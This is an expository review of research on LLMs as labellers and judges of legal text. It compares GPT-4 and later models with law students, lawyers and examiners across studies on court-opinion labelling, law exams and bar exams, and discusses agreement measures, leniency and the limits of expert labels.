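Koutcheme and colleagues described their Dart test as close to earlier work on using ChatGPT models "as a judge in more specific domains such as law". But the paper they cite for this, *Efficient Classification of Student Help Requests in Programming Courses* by Savelka, Denny and colleagues (2023), is about programming courses, not law. It tests whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can sort students' requests for help into categories such as debugging and implementation.

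They probably meant another paper from the same year with the same first author. In *Can GPT-4 Support Analysis of Textual Data* (2023), Savelka, Ashley and colleagues had GPT-4 label sentences that judges had written in American court opinions. Here too, GPT-4 did not grade another model's writing, which is a related but different skill.

### Four levels of usefulness

Lawyers who disagree about a phrase in a statute search past decisions for sentences that explain it. One American statute, for example, defines an "enterprise" partly by its "common business purpose" but does not define that phrase. A court's remark that separate businesses don't share such a purpose just because they use the same service is helpful. A sentence that only repeats the statute is not. The annotators sorted sentences into four levels:

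- **High value**: the sentence explicitly explains the phrase.
- **Certain value**: it does not, but it gives grounds for some conclusion about the meaning, even a vague one.
- **Potential value**: it adds some information to the statute but does not help to explain the phrase.
- **No value**: it adds nothing useful.

Savelka and colleagues chose 256 sentences about five phrases, including "digital musical recording" and "semiconductor chip product". Eleven law students labelled the sentences, and two legal scholars then went over them to produce consensus labels. Savelka and colleagues used the annotators' guidelines, which were several pages long, almost unchanged as the prompt for GPT-4. They replaced "students" with "system", turned a flow chart into a list of questions and cut some examples to save space.

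### How GPT-4 could match the students and still be wrong half the time

GPT-4 chose the consensus label for only 46% of the sentences, and its labels agreed with the consensus at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51. The students' agreement with the consensus ranged from 0.1 to 0.6 and fell into two groups, one above 0.5 and one below 0.4. Savelka and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was on par with the better group, although its alpha was near the bottom of that group. The two scholars agreed with each other at 0.79.

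These results are compatible because this alpha must penalise confusing neighbouring levels less than confusing distant ones. Two raters who assign four labels at random disagree at most 75% of the time, and GPT-4 disagreed with the consensus 54% of the time. If every mistake counted the same, alpha could be no higher than 1 − 0.54/0.75, or 0.28, but the published value is 0.51. Many of GPT-4's mistakes were between neighbouring levels, with "potential value" sentences rated one level too high or too low.

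The consensus labels were also uneven, with 160 of the 256 sentences labelled "potential value". A program that gave every sentence that label would be right 62.5% of the time, compared with 46% for GPT-4, but its alpha would be slightly below zero and it would never find a useful sentence. Accuracy alone therefore makes GPT-4 look worse than it was. The paper doesn't report the students' accuracy, so it can't be compared with GPT-4's.

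Matching a good student is a modest achievement, since the students' labels were a first draft for the scholars to correct. The comparison may also have slightly favoured the students, because their labels contributed to the consensus and GPT-4's did not. GPT-4 fell well short of the stricter standard of agreement between qualified experts.

Smywiński-Pohl, Libal and colleagues (2025), in *Are Manual Annotations Necessary for Statutory Interpretations Retrieval?*, showed that labels of this quality can be useful. They gave the same task to Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from Alibaba, on more than 11,000 sentences, and it chose the right label 51% of the time. (They also give GPT-4's accuracy as 0.51, but that figure is GPT-4's alpha.) They then ranked the sentences for each phrase using a score based on the probabilities Qwen assigned to the four labels. On a measure that equals 1 for a perfect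 ranking, Qwen scored 0.78 for the top ten sentences and 0.85 for the top hundred. The best single models trained on human labels scored about 0.79 on both. The exact label matters little to a lawyer using a search tool, as long as the best sentences appear near the top.

### What changed when the prompt changed

Savelka and colleagues also had GPT-4 label sentences either one at a time or in batches of several dozen, which was much cheaper. In half of the runs, it had to explain each label before giving it. They then narrowed the definition of "certain value" and repeated all four combinations.

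| GPT-4's output | Accuracy, original guidelines | Alpha | Accuracy, narrowed definition | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 46% | 0.51 | 55% | 0.53 |
| Explanation, then one label | 40% | 0.44 | 57% | 0.48 |
| Batch of labels | 45% | 0.42 | 46% | 0.42 |
| Batch of short explanations and labels | 29% | 0.19 | 46% | 0.27 |

Asking GPT-4 for explanations lowered alpha in every comparison. With the original guidelines, it also made GPT-4 use "certain value" even more often. When one sentence mentioned a convention on cybercrime, GPT-4 wrote that this gave "useful context" for the meaning of "cybercrime". The guidelines accepted grounds for conclusions that were "modest or quite vague", and a model that has to write down a reason can nearly always find one that meets that standard.

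GPT-4's explanations did not always match its labels either. It wrote that one sentence explained what would not qualify as a digital musical recording. That is a good reason for "high value", the correct label, but GPT-4 chose "certain value".

The new definition reserved "certain value" for sentences that explain the phrase implicitly. With single labels, accuracy rose from 46% to 55%, but alpha barely changed and GPT-4 now rarely used the label. The gain is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers found the problem and tested the fix on the same 256 sentences. When Smywiński-Pohl and colleagues made the same change for Qwen, accuracy rose only from 51% to 54%, and the ranking got slightly worse.

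The new wording brought GPT-4 closer to the consensus labels, which people had decided on under the old wording. The annotators had apparently applied "certain value" more narrowly than their guidelines required.

The prompt printed in the help-requests paper contradicts itself. It first says that the code "dr" is for debugging requests that include an error and "dx" is for those that include the expected outcome, but later swaps the two. On these finer categories, the two researchers who coded the requests agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.75, while GPT-4 agreed with their labels at 0.52. The contradiction may explain part of the gap, since the researchers knew what the categories meant.

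The last experiment compared GPT-4 with itself. Runs that used the same guidelines but different output formats agreed at alphas between 0.27 and 0.83. The researchers had set the model to avoid randomness, so chance variation is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement. They call the differences in the prompt small and related to formatting. This is a little misleading, because labelling dozens of sentences at once or explaining each label changes the task, not just the layout. Agreement was highest, at 0.78 and 0.83, between the two formats that took one sentence at a time. In all the other comparisons it was 0.58 or lower, well below the agreement between the two scholars.

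Checking a model judge against expert labels therefore validates only the prompt and output format used in the check. A researcher who validates a judge on single answers and then switches to batches to save money may be using a noticeably different judge. Accuracy alone might not reveal the change. Under the original guidelines, batching lowered GPT-4's accuracy by only one point, but alpha fell from 0.51 to 0.42 because GPT-4 did better on the common "potential value" sentences and worse on all the others.

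### Formal and grand reasoning

A second 2023 study, *Modeling Legal Reasoning* by Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues, came to a much more negative conclusion about GPT-4. It tested whether models could recognise two styles of reasoning in US Supreme Court opinions. A *formal* paragraph treats the law as a closed system of rules and applies them without regard to the consequences. A *grand* paragraph treats the law as something judges keep improving in light of political, social and economic factors. Paragraphs that did neither got the label "none".

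The human annotators were four senior law students, who took weeks to become consistent. They labelled paragraphs, measured their agreement every week, discussed the hard cases and revised their instructions. Their agreement improved after they received a chart that broke the decision into steps, and it reached an alpha of 0.63. They then labelled 2,748 paragraphs, of which 68% were "none", 20% "grand" and 12% "formal".

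Three separate prompts gave GPT-4 the same definitions, examples or decision steps as the students. The researchers compared it with LEGAL-BERT, a much smaller model trained on legal texts, which they trained further on three-quarters of the students' labels. Their main measure was macro F1, the average of the labels' F1 scores. The last two columns of the table are derived from the published results for each label.

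| Approach | Published macro F1 | Average F1 over the three labels | Share of paragraphs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with definitions | 0.22 | 0.46 | 48% |
| GPT-4 with examples | 0.45 | 0.48 | 52% |
| GPT-4 with decision steps | 0.34 | 0.49 | 63% |
| LEGAL-BERT, trained on the labels | 0.70 | 0.70 | 80% |
| Always "none" | – | – | 68% |

The published averages for GPT-4 are too low to be averages of its scores on the three labels alone. The most likely reason is that GPT-4 occasionally replied with something other than the three labels, and the software counted each stray reply as an extra category with a score of zero. Precision and recall are too low by the same proportion, which fits this explanation. The apparent drop to 0.22 therefore comes mostly from the averaging. GPT-4 scored between 0.46 and 0.49 on the three labels with every prompt, which was still far below LEGAL-BERT.

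Given only definitions, GPT-4 labelled about 42% of the paragraphs formal, compared with the students' 12%. It made a similar mistake in a simpler test of whether a paragraph interpreted a statute at all. It found 89% of the paragraphs that did, but only 43% of the paragraphs it flagged were correct. As with its overuse of "certain value" and its false passes on programming feedback, GPT-4 too often found the quality it had been told to look for.

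The findings of the two legal studies differ less than their conclusions suggest. In both, GPT-4 with the basic instructions labelled about half of the texts correctly and did worse than a program that always chose the most common label. Savelka and colleagues compared GPT-4 with individual students, some of whom had agreed poorly with the scholars. Thalken and colleagues compared it with the settled labels of a team that had practised together, and with a model trained on those labels. They also caution that they tried few prompts beyond the students' instructions and that a better one might exist.

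### Labels that depend on context and convention

GPT-4 may have made some of its errors on single paragraphs because it lacked context. *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* (Ringe, 2026) discusses a German example, in which the Federal Constitutional Court quotes the word "redetermination" from section 46 of the electoral law. Read alone, the sentence looks like an argument from the wording of section 46. But the preceding sentence shows that the court is interpreting section 37 and cites section 46 only for comparison, which makes it an argument from the structure of the statute. Four recent models reached average F1 scores of 70 to 79 out of 100 on Ringe's tasks, and prompts optimised by a program were not consistently better than the ones he wrote by hand.

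Other labels depend on local convention. In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism*, Koref, Held and colleagues (2025) labelled arguments from a law's drafting history in Czech decisions as non-formalistic, but they note that such arguments could count as formalistic in Germany. A model that followed the German view would be scored as wrong on these arguments without having misread them. A model trained on expert labels learns the local convention, which may partly explain LEGAL-BERT's advantage over GPT-4.

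Newer models do considerably better relative to people. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, had three law-trained annotators answer 14 questions about each of 220 Supreme Court opinions, such as whether the opinion follows the text of a law or its purpose. Pairs of annotators gave the same answer 69% of the time, and ten models from 2026 agreed with the annotators about as often. One question, which contrasts strict rules with real-world consequences, is close to the distinction between formal and grand reasoning. It was among the five questions on which annotators agreed most, 76% to 81% of the time, and the models agreed with the annotators on those five 75% to 79% of the time.

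The models were also more likely to answer "hard to say" where the annotators were split. They agreed with people more when they saw the majority opinion and the dissent together, as the annotators had. These results don't measure how far models have improved since 2023, because the models read whole opinions instead of single paragraphs and the three annotators agreed less with each other (kappa 0.474).

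### From labelling to grading

A model could label court opinions as well as the scholars and still be poor at grading legal answers. A sentence is labelled "high value" if it explicitly explains the phrase, whether or not the explanation is good law. Labellers can usually ignore whether it is good law, because a court wrote the sentence. But if a model invents a ruling that defines "cybercrime", the sentence still meets the definition of "high value", and a model grading the answer has to notice that the ruling doesn't exist. It also has to notice what the answer leaves out, such as an exception or a deadline, which can't be found by labelling the sentences it contains.

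The Dart test is a small piece of evidence for this difference. In preliminary trials, Koutcheme and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether the feedback contained unwanted material, such as a full solution that the prompt had forbidden. They report that it was "perfect" at this but give no figures. Recognising a forbidden solution is a labelling task. GPT-4 did far worse at judging completeness, which required it to find the bugs itself.

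These studies can't detect self-preference either, because human judges wrote the court opinions.

Poor labelling is stronger evidence about a model's grading than good labelling is. A model that scores legal answers on a four-level rubric has to apply written definitions to legal text, which GPT-4 did inconsistently in 2023. If it can't distinguish "certain value" from "potential value", there is little reason to trust it to distinguish "good" from "adequate" on a similarly worded scale. This inference is weaker when the model has a correct answer to compare with.

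Expert labels are also an imperfect standard. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), which examined messages from school educators, an expert who did not know the source of each label preferred the models' labels about as often as the human coders'. The expert sometimes preferred the model's label even when the coders agreed with one another. The legal studies did not include a blind comparison like this, so some of GPT-4's labels that differed from the consensus may have been defensible.

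## Scoring legal answers: model judges against panels of lawyers

Unlike labelling court opinions, grading a legal answer requires a judge to decide whether the answer applies the right law and whether anything is missing. Several research groups have had model judges and lawyers score the same model-written legal texts. In most of these studies, the model judge also received a professor's solution or a court's own decision, and the strongest judges then came fairly close to the lawyers. The lawyers' agreement with one another ranged from nearly perfect to little better than chance, depending mostly on how narrow their question was.

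### Law exams from Zurich

*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) draws on 340 law exams from the University of Zurich, with 2,841 open questions and the professors' model answers. Two of the researchers, both with doctoral-level legal training, wrote a grading prompt for GPT-4o and revised it on trial answers until they were satisfied with the model's marks. GPT-4o receives the question, the professor's answer and the answer under review. It writes an explanation and feedback, then gives a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The score is meant to reflect how much of the professor's answer the response covers, so two of four sub-points would earn about 0.5.

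One question concerns a contract between A and B, who live in Switzerland, and C, who lives in France. A clause in the contract provides for disputes to go either to arbitration in Switzerland or to French courts. B wants to start arbitration against A, and the student must say whether the Swiss Private International Law Act governs the clause's validity. The professor's answer is that it does not, because the Act's chapter on arbitration requires at least one party from abroad, and the Swiss Federal Supreme Court counts only the parties to the proceedings, here A and B. A model answered that the Act does apply and relied on the wrong article. The judge gave this answer 0.2, and all the faults it listed were departures from the professor's answer.

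Comparing an answer with the professor's is much easier than solving the problem, but it may lead the judge to mark down a good answer. The professor notes that the court's view is disputed, so a lawyer might accept a well-argued answer that went the other way. Under the prompt, the judge must penalise departures from the professor's answer unless it is certain that they are legally correct.

Three Swiss lawyers, who had completed or were pursuing doctorates, scored 50 answers from 0 to 10, which took each of them about ten hours. They worked independently, but they were coauthors of the study and had seen the judge's prompt, which may have brought their standards closer to the judge's. Even so, two experts differed by 1.95 points on average. Their marks correlated at 0.70, but their quadratic weighted kappa was 0.49. The lower kappa suggests that some experts marked more strictly than others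 or used more of the scale.

### The alternative annotator test

With experts this far apart, a judge's agreement with their average is hard to interpret, because no single expert would match the average perfectly either. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the judge with each expert in turn. With three experts, the test works like this:

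1. Leave out one expert.
2. For each answer, see whether the judge or the left-out expert came closer to the other two. If those two gave 4 and 6, a judge's mark of 6 is one point from their average and the left-out expert's mark of 8 is three points away, so the judge wins.
3. Calculate the share of answers on which the judge was at least as close as the expert, and the share on which the expert was at least as close as the judge. A tie counts for both.
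4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the expert's share minus an allowance, written ε, which reflects the lower cost of a judge.
5. Repeat this for the other two experts and correct for having run three tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the experts.

Calderon and colleagues call the average of the judge's shares its advantage probability.

Fan and colleagues applied the test with ε set to 0, which gave the judge no allowance. Their judge was an ensemble of GPT-4o and two open Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B, and it gave each answer the lowest of the three models' scores. It beat the three experts on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers. All three results were significant, and the advantage probability was 0.71. Fan and colleagues concluded that the ensemble was a "statistically justified replacement" for the experts.

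### Whether middling marks can win the test

An average of two marks is rarely extreme, so a judge might often come close to it just by avoiding high and low marks. Fan and colleagues tested the simplest case of this, hypothetical judges that gave every answer the same mark. The best of them, which always gave 3 or always gave 4, had an advantage probability of 0.507. About half the time, they came as close to two experts as the third expert did, a sign of how much the experts disagreed. But no constant mark beat any expert significantly, and the ensemble's advantage probability of 0.71 is well above 0.507, so the ensemble must have distinguished better answers from worse ones.

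It is less clear that the ensemble was better at this than the experts. Suppose each expert's mark is the correct mark plus a random error, and the errors are independent and of the same typical size. A judge that always gave the correct mark would win only 1/2 + arcsin(1/√3)/π of the comparisons, or about 70%, because the other two experts' marks, which set the target, also contain errors. The ensemble won 71%, and Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, won 78% on its own. Neither is likely to mark Swiss law exams flawlessly, so something besides accuracy probably helps a judge win.

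The most obvious possible explanation is middling severity. A strict expert and a lenient one will both be far from their colleagues' average, even if they rank the answers well, while a judge of middling severity will be closer to it. The results for the ensemble's individual members offer some support for this explanation. Alone, GPT-4o had an advantage probability of 0.66, DeepSeek-V3 0.57 and Qwen3-32B only 0.53, barely more than giving every answer the same mark would achieve. GPT-4o's marks were also 1.19 points above the experts' on average. The ensemble reduces such leniency by taking the lowest score, and some of the gain from 0.66 to 0.71 may come from that and not from better judgement of the law.

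The published wins and losses add up to 50 for each expert, so each tie must have counted for one side only. The judge and the experts all used an eleven-point scale, so ties should be fairly common. If ties counted as wins for the judge, its lead is overstated. Under the original rules, the ensemble would still have passed if eight of the 50 comparisons with each expert were ties, but with ten ties it would not have beaten any expert significantly. Fan and colleagues also chose this ensemble after comparing twelve judges on the same 50 answers, which makes its result slightly optimistic.

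A newer test fails a judge that gives every item the same middling mark, because a constant mark weakens the pattern that the human marks share. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) repeatedly draw three human marks per item, replace one with the judge's mark, and calculate how much the panel's Krippendorff's alpha changes. The judge passes if the panel's disagreement rises by less than a set margin, normally 10%. In simulations where the researchers knew whether the judge was better or worse than the people, this test was correct more often than the older one. It often needs about 100 items, twice as many as Fan and colleagues had. Across 20 real datasets, 95 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset passed, even with each judge using its best prompt.

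The Zurich result is therefore good evidence that the ensemble could serve as one member of this panel without making the panel's marks less consistent. It is much weaker evidence that the ensemble matches the experts in legal knowledge, because the professor had already supplied the law.

### Taking the lowest of three scores

Taking the lowest score makes a panel of judges stricter, unlike taking a majority vote. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark built on German public law exams, cites another result that favours combining judges. On German exam scripts, combining three models raised agreement with expert marks (weighted kappa) by up to 0.15 over the best single model when the models had the full grading context.

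The rule also lowers the marks of good answers, and by different amounts for different models. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-4o gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers an average of 82 and GPT-5's answers 78. The ensemble gave them 67 and 70, which reversed their order. The 50 expert-marked answers are too few to show which order is right.

Fan and colleagues also use an ensemble because a single judge may favour its own answers, and they report that Qwen3-32B did. It gave its own answers 57 points, while the other two judges gave them 45 or 46. But it scored some unrelated models just as generously. It gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, an average of 52, compared with 35 from GPT-4o and 39 from DeepSeek-V3. General leniency towards weak answers explains Qwen3-32B's marks at least as well as self-preference does.

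### Facts, articles and analysis in the Greek bar exam

The judge in *GreekBarBench* scores the facts, the articles cited and the analysis separately from 1 to 10, which helps show whether it objects to the same things as a lawyer in a way that a single mark can't. In one case, a dermatologist's assistant burns a patient's face with acid from a mislabelled bottle, and the question is who is liable. The reference answer holds the assistant liable for her own negligence under Article 914 of the Greek Civil Code, and the dermatologist liable as her employer under Article 922. A response that named only the assistant could score well on the facts but lose marks for the missing article and the incomplete conclusion.

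Two practising Greek lawyers scored five models' answers to each of 87 questions in this way. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.74. The researchers then compared seven model judges with the lawyers using soft pairwise accuracy, a measure from machine translation research, which measures how closely a judge's confidence that one model writes better answers than another matches the lawyers' confidence.

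For each pair of models i and j, the calculation starts from the lawyers' scores. The software builds 1,000 imaginary models, each of which receives either i's or j's score on every question at random. The share of these that produce a difference at least as large as the real one is the p-value, p_h. A p-value near 0 means that the lawyers' scores clearly favour i, near 1 that they clearly favour j, and near 0.5 that they don't separate the two. The same procedure with the judge's scores gives p_m. Soft pairwise accuracy is the average of

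1 − |p_h − p_m|

over all pairs of models. If the lawyers' p-value is 0.02 and the judge's is 0.04, the pair contributes 0.98. If the judge also prefers i but less clearly, with a p-value of 0.30, the pair contributes 0.72. A plain count of correct rankings would treat these two cases alike.

The table compares a simple prompt that included the reference answer with one that also pointed out the passages the legal experts had marked in that answer.

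| Judge | Simple prompt | With marked passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.723 | 0.856 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.807 | 0.855 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.751 | 0.794 |
| Llama-Krikri-8B (a Greek model) | 0.747 | 0.751 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.819 | 0.749 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.695 | 0.708 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.542 | 0.372 |

The marked passages helped GPT-4.1-mini most and made Gemma-3-27B and GPT-4.1-nano worse. In the Python feedback experiment, a weak judge could also gain nothing from a correct description of the bug. Detailed guidance seems to help only when the judge is good enough to use it.

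By the same measure, the two lawyers agreed with each other at 0.85, so the best judges appear to match them. The comparison slightly favours the judges, because the researchers compared them with the two lawyers' combined scores, which contain less random error than one lawyer's. A judge that gave random scores would still average between 0.5 and 0.75, depending on how clearly the lawyers preferred one model to another, so several of the judges in the table may be little better than random.

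Soft pairwise accuracy compares rankings of models rather than marks for single answers, so, like correlation, it does not detect leniency. This weakens one of the study's main findings, that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 outperform the average candidate in the Greek bar exam. The judge gave those models 8.40 and 8.32, while the official examiners gave the candidates 7.78 on average. The agreement study does not show that the judge and the examiners mark to the same standard, and the researchers call the candidates' marks illustrative. When the two lawyers marked answers to the 2024 exam, all five models they assessed scored below the average candidate.

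### Legal issues one by one

The closest legal counterpart to completeness comes from Korea. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) had models predict the outcome of real civil and administrative cases and explain their reasoning. The rubric for each case is a tree of the issues the court decided. In one case, a beneficiary sues an insurance company that refuses to pay after a death. The company must pay if the death was a sudden, fortuitous and external accident, and whether it was external depends on whether the person choked or died of an existing condition. A model could correctly predict that the court would dismiss the claim but not discuss the cause of death.

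For each issue, the judge decides whether the response covers it and, if so, whether it reaches the court's conclusion. A response can earn up to 10 points: 5 for the correct final order, up to 2 for covering the issues, and up to 3 for reaching the correct conclusions on them. Coverage is a graded version of completeness, since a response gets credit for each issue it mentions instead of failing if it misses one. The score has no counterpart to selectivity, so a response loses no points for discussing an issue that doesn't exist or citing an invented precedent, unless that leads it to a wrong conclusion.

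Seven licensed lawyers, divided into two groups, checked responses to 44 cases with a total of 300 issues. The two groups' scores agreed at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87. GPT and Gemini judges agreed with the lawyers at 0.62 to 0.74, while a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, reached 0.20. Half of the score depends on the final order, which is fairly easy to check against the court's decision, so agreement on the harder issues may be lower than these figures.

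When Gemini 2.0 Flash and the lawyers disagreed, the model had usually counted an issue as covered or correct and the lawyers had not. According to Lee and colleagues, it tended to accept legal concepts that were similar but not the same. Yet its instructions were in some ways stricter than the lawyers'. It was told to be very strict about legal terms, such as the difference between ownership and possession, while the lawyers were told to apply a loose standard when deciding whether a response mentioned an issue.

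Lee and colleagues also had ten models grade answers with a single score from 0 to 10, with the full court judgment in the prompt. Every pair of models agreed more closely when they used the issue list instead. The list therefore makes model judges more consistent with one another, but because the lawyers did not give overall scores, the test does not show how much closer the list brings the models to lawyers.

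*LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) describes a method that needs no court decision or reference answer. The judge divides an answer about a legal document into separate pieces of information, called "Legal Data Points", checks whether each is correct and relevant, and then looks for important omissions. This covers both selectivity and completeness, but the judge must find the omissions by itself, as in the Dart test. Human experts agreed with one another more when they reviewed answers with the tool's help, possibly because it drew their attention to the right points or because it led them all to the same opinion.

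### Judging without a model answer

Two studies from 2026 tested model judges without giving them a reference answer, and the results were very different. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring. Six people with legal training rated how likely each system was to comply with a particular article of the EU's AI Act on a scale of 1 to 5, with three raters per excerpt. The model judges received the same material, including the text of the article.

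GPT-4o's ratings agreed with the median expert rating at a weighted kappa of 0.775, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's at 0.863. Gemini was within one point of the median on all but seven excerpts. These are some of the best results for any judge of legal text, but the task was unusually favourable. The question concerned a single article, and the judge was given its text. The researchers had also told the model that wrote the excerpts whether to comply with the article and, if not, how to breach it. This gave the excerpts a wide range of quality, which raises agreement, and probably made many of the breaches easy to spot, whereas a real company has good reason to describe its weaknesses less plainly.

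In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. For ten cases, they used two techniques to extract the passages the model's predictions depended on, and a legal expert picked out the passages that supported a violation. A second expert, who saw only the extracts, then decided whether each of the 30 sets supported a violation and whether it was sufficient to establish one. Three open models from 2023 and 2024 answered the same questions.

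The models' kappas with the second expert ranged from −0.23 to 0.40. Llama-3.1-70B had the highest, but with only 30 sets, its 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.71. Only two of the study's 18 kappas have intervals entirely above zero. Showing the models some of the expert's assessments as examples helped Gemma-2-27B but made Llama slightly worse.

The low agreement is surprising because many of the automatic extracts were obviously useless. One technique produced fragments such as "the city . 6 . on an", and the second expert rejected nine of its ten sets on both criteria. The first expert, by contrast, had selected whole paragraphs. A judge that could only tell coherent text from fragments might be expected to agree with the second expert fairly often. But the models were well behind the best of their time, and only one expert did the assessment, so nobody knows how closely another lawyer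 would have agreed.

### Where judges are too generous

GPT-4o was lenient both with and without a reference answer. It was 1.19 points too generous on a scale from 0 to 10 in the Zurich study, and 0.46 points too generous on a scale from 1 to 5 on AI Act compliance. Both errors are between 11% and 12% of the range. o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, was even more lenient, rating 54% of the excerpts above the median expert and only 2% below. Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly stricter than the experts in both studies, so leniency depends on the model.

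Prompting a model judge to be severe is a poor remedy for leniency. When Marino and colleagues told GPT-4o to be "harsh" and "critical", it became less lenient, but its marks agreed less well with the experts' on every other measure. This would be expected if the model lowered its marks without finding more of the real faults.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the written exam for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal, which decides public procurement disputes. The official examining committee marked their work, and so did GPT-4o, with the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis in its prompt. GPT-4o gave very high marks for the use of legal provisions and for logic. In its comments, the committee pointed out many legal and logical weaknesses in the same work, most of which GPT-4o had overlooked. A correct solution sets out what an answer should contain, but it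 may not list the ways an argument can go wrong.

Exceptions to this leniency include the judge in *Beyond Case Law*, which was stricter than the human raters when it compared answers about legislation with the official answers. Model judges seem more likely to be too lenient when they assess an argument than when they match a short answer.

### How much lawyers disagree

The table below lists the studies whose conditions are all known, from highest to lowest agreement between lawyers. The measures differ, so figures in different rows aren't comparable, and even the two figures within a row are not always roughly comparable.

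| Study | Judge | Reference supplied | Lawyers with each other | Judge with lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | GPT and Gemini models | The court's issues and conclusions | Alpha 0.87 | Alpha 0.62–0.74 |
| *GreekBarBench* | GPT-4.1-mini | Model answer with marked passages | Alpha 0.74; soft pairwise accuracy 0.85 | Soft pairwise accuracy 0.86 |
| Marino and colleagues | GPT-4o | None, only the text of the law | Alpha 0.65 | Weighted kappa 0.78 with the median |
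| Fan and colleagues | Lowest score of three models | Professor's answer | Weighted kappa 0.49 | Closer than an expert on 34 to 37 of 50 answers |
| Namazov and colleagues | Three open models | None | One expert | Kappa −0.23 to 0.40 |

The Korean lawyers agreed most, and they had the narrowest questions. They only had to decide whether a response mentioned a given issue and reached the same conclusion as the court. The Zurich experts had to give a whole answer one mark, so they could disagree about how heavily to penalize each mistake. *LexPilot* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for legal consultations, fits this pattern. Two legal experts answered narrow questions, such as whether a consultation was complete or lacked necessary information, and agreed at an average kappa of 0.91. DeepSeek-R1, the model judge, agreed with them at 0.85.

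Much of the remaining disagreement comes from some raters being harsher than others. In the AI Act study, one of the six raters scored about 0.9 points below the others and another scored 0.6 points above. Without those two, alpha would have been 0.79 instead of 0.65. Some disputes were more serious. For one credit-scoring system, one rater thought compliance was very unlikely and the other two thought it was very likely. The median of three scores hides such a dispute, and a model judge that agreed with the first rater would be marked wrong.

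At the other extreme, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three people score models' reasoning about human rights cases. Their alpha for how comprehensive the reasoning was came to only 0.09, although all three ranked the three experimental conditions in the same order. Three model judges agreed with each other much better, with an alpha of 0.41, but their scores correlated with the human average at only 0.16 to 0.33. The low agreement among the people partly explains these weak correlations. If alpha is taken as the reliability of one person's scores, an average of three has a reliability of about 0.23, and even a perfect judge could not be expected to correlate with it much above 0.5. Omar and colleagues advise against using their test when human agreement is below 0.2.

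The same result is a reason for caution about studies that treat agreement between models as evidence of quality. *Magis-Bench* (2026) sets models tasks at the level of a magistrate. Its four model judges ranked the tested models almost identically (0.984 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement), which the paper interprets as a sign that the judges were responding to real differences in quality. However, as in the study of mathematics tutoring with images, this agreement does not rule out shared errors.

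In *AppellateGen* (2026), a paper on model-written appeal judgments, four legal experts reviewed 50 cases. The model judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.77 for whether the verdict was consistent, 0.71 for logical reasoning, 0.63 for the application of the law and 0.45 for the facts. The paper calls the agreement on its one categorical question "substantial", but the kappa was 0.452, which is only "moderate" on the usual scale. As in the Polish exam, the result of a case seems easier for a model judge to check than the material that supports it.

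### Feedback on legal writing

No published study appears to compare a model judge with lawyers or law teachers at grading feedback on legal writing. The studies above all concern answers, predictions or documents. A judge that can mark a legal essay might still miss a mistake in advice on how to improve it.

The closest studies are only loosely related to grading legal feedback. In *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), a model judge re-marked three handwritten scripts from the Brazilian bar exam, to which examiners had given 10, 8.15 and 6.1 out of 10. Successful candidates had shared the scripts online, so the sample contained no failing script. Fan and colleagues' judge writes feedback "in the style of a university professor" before it gives a score, but their experts marked only the answers. In the Polish study, people compared the judge's comments with the committee's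 and found the judge's superficial, which is evidence of how well GPT-4o writes legal feedback but not of how well it grades such feedback.

The results for model-written answers may not carry over to students' work. Fan and colleagues tried their judge on some human answers and found that its scores matched the experts' less well. They had designed the judge's prompt for the longer answers that models produce, whereas law students write briefly and under time pressure.

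A legal version of the Dart test would need more expert work than any of these studies required. A lawyer would first have to list the real errors in each student's text, including missing arguments, so that others could check the feedback for completeness. To check selectivity, someone would also have to look up every authority the feedback cites.

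## How dietitians' and psychologists' reasons differ from GPT-4's

When an LLM judge and an expert disagree, they may have weighed the same merits differently, or one of them may have missed a dangerous error. Agreement figures don't distinguish these cases, but written reasons can help to. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, collected such reasons in dietetics and mental health, where bad advice can hurt someone.

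The study used 25 questions in each field, each with two model-written answers. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer in their own field. GPT-4 chose between the same pairs, and both the experts and GPT-4 explained each choice. Random guessing in a pairwise comparison like this gives 50% agreement, so the percentages below can't be compared with results from single-answer grading.

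| | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |

Each field had only 25 questions, so a single question changes the result by 4 percentage points. When told to act as an expert, GPT-4 matched the experts on one more question in each field, which is too few to show that the instruction works. The 95% interval for 16 matches out of 25 runs from about 45% to 80%, which includes both guessing and the experts' own level.

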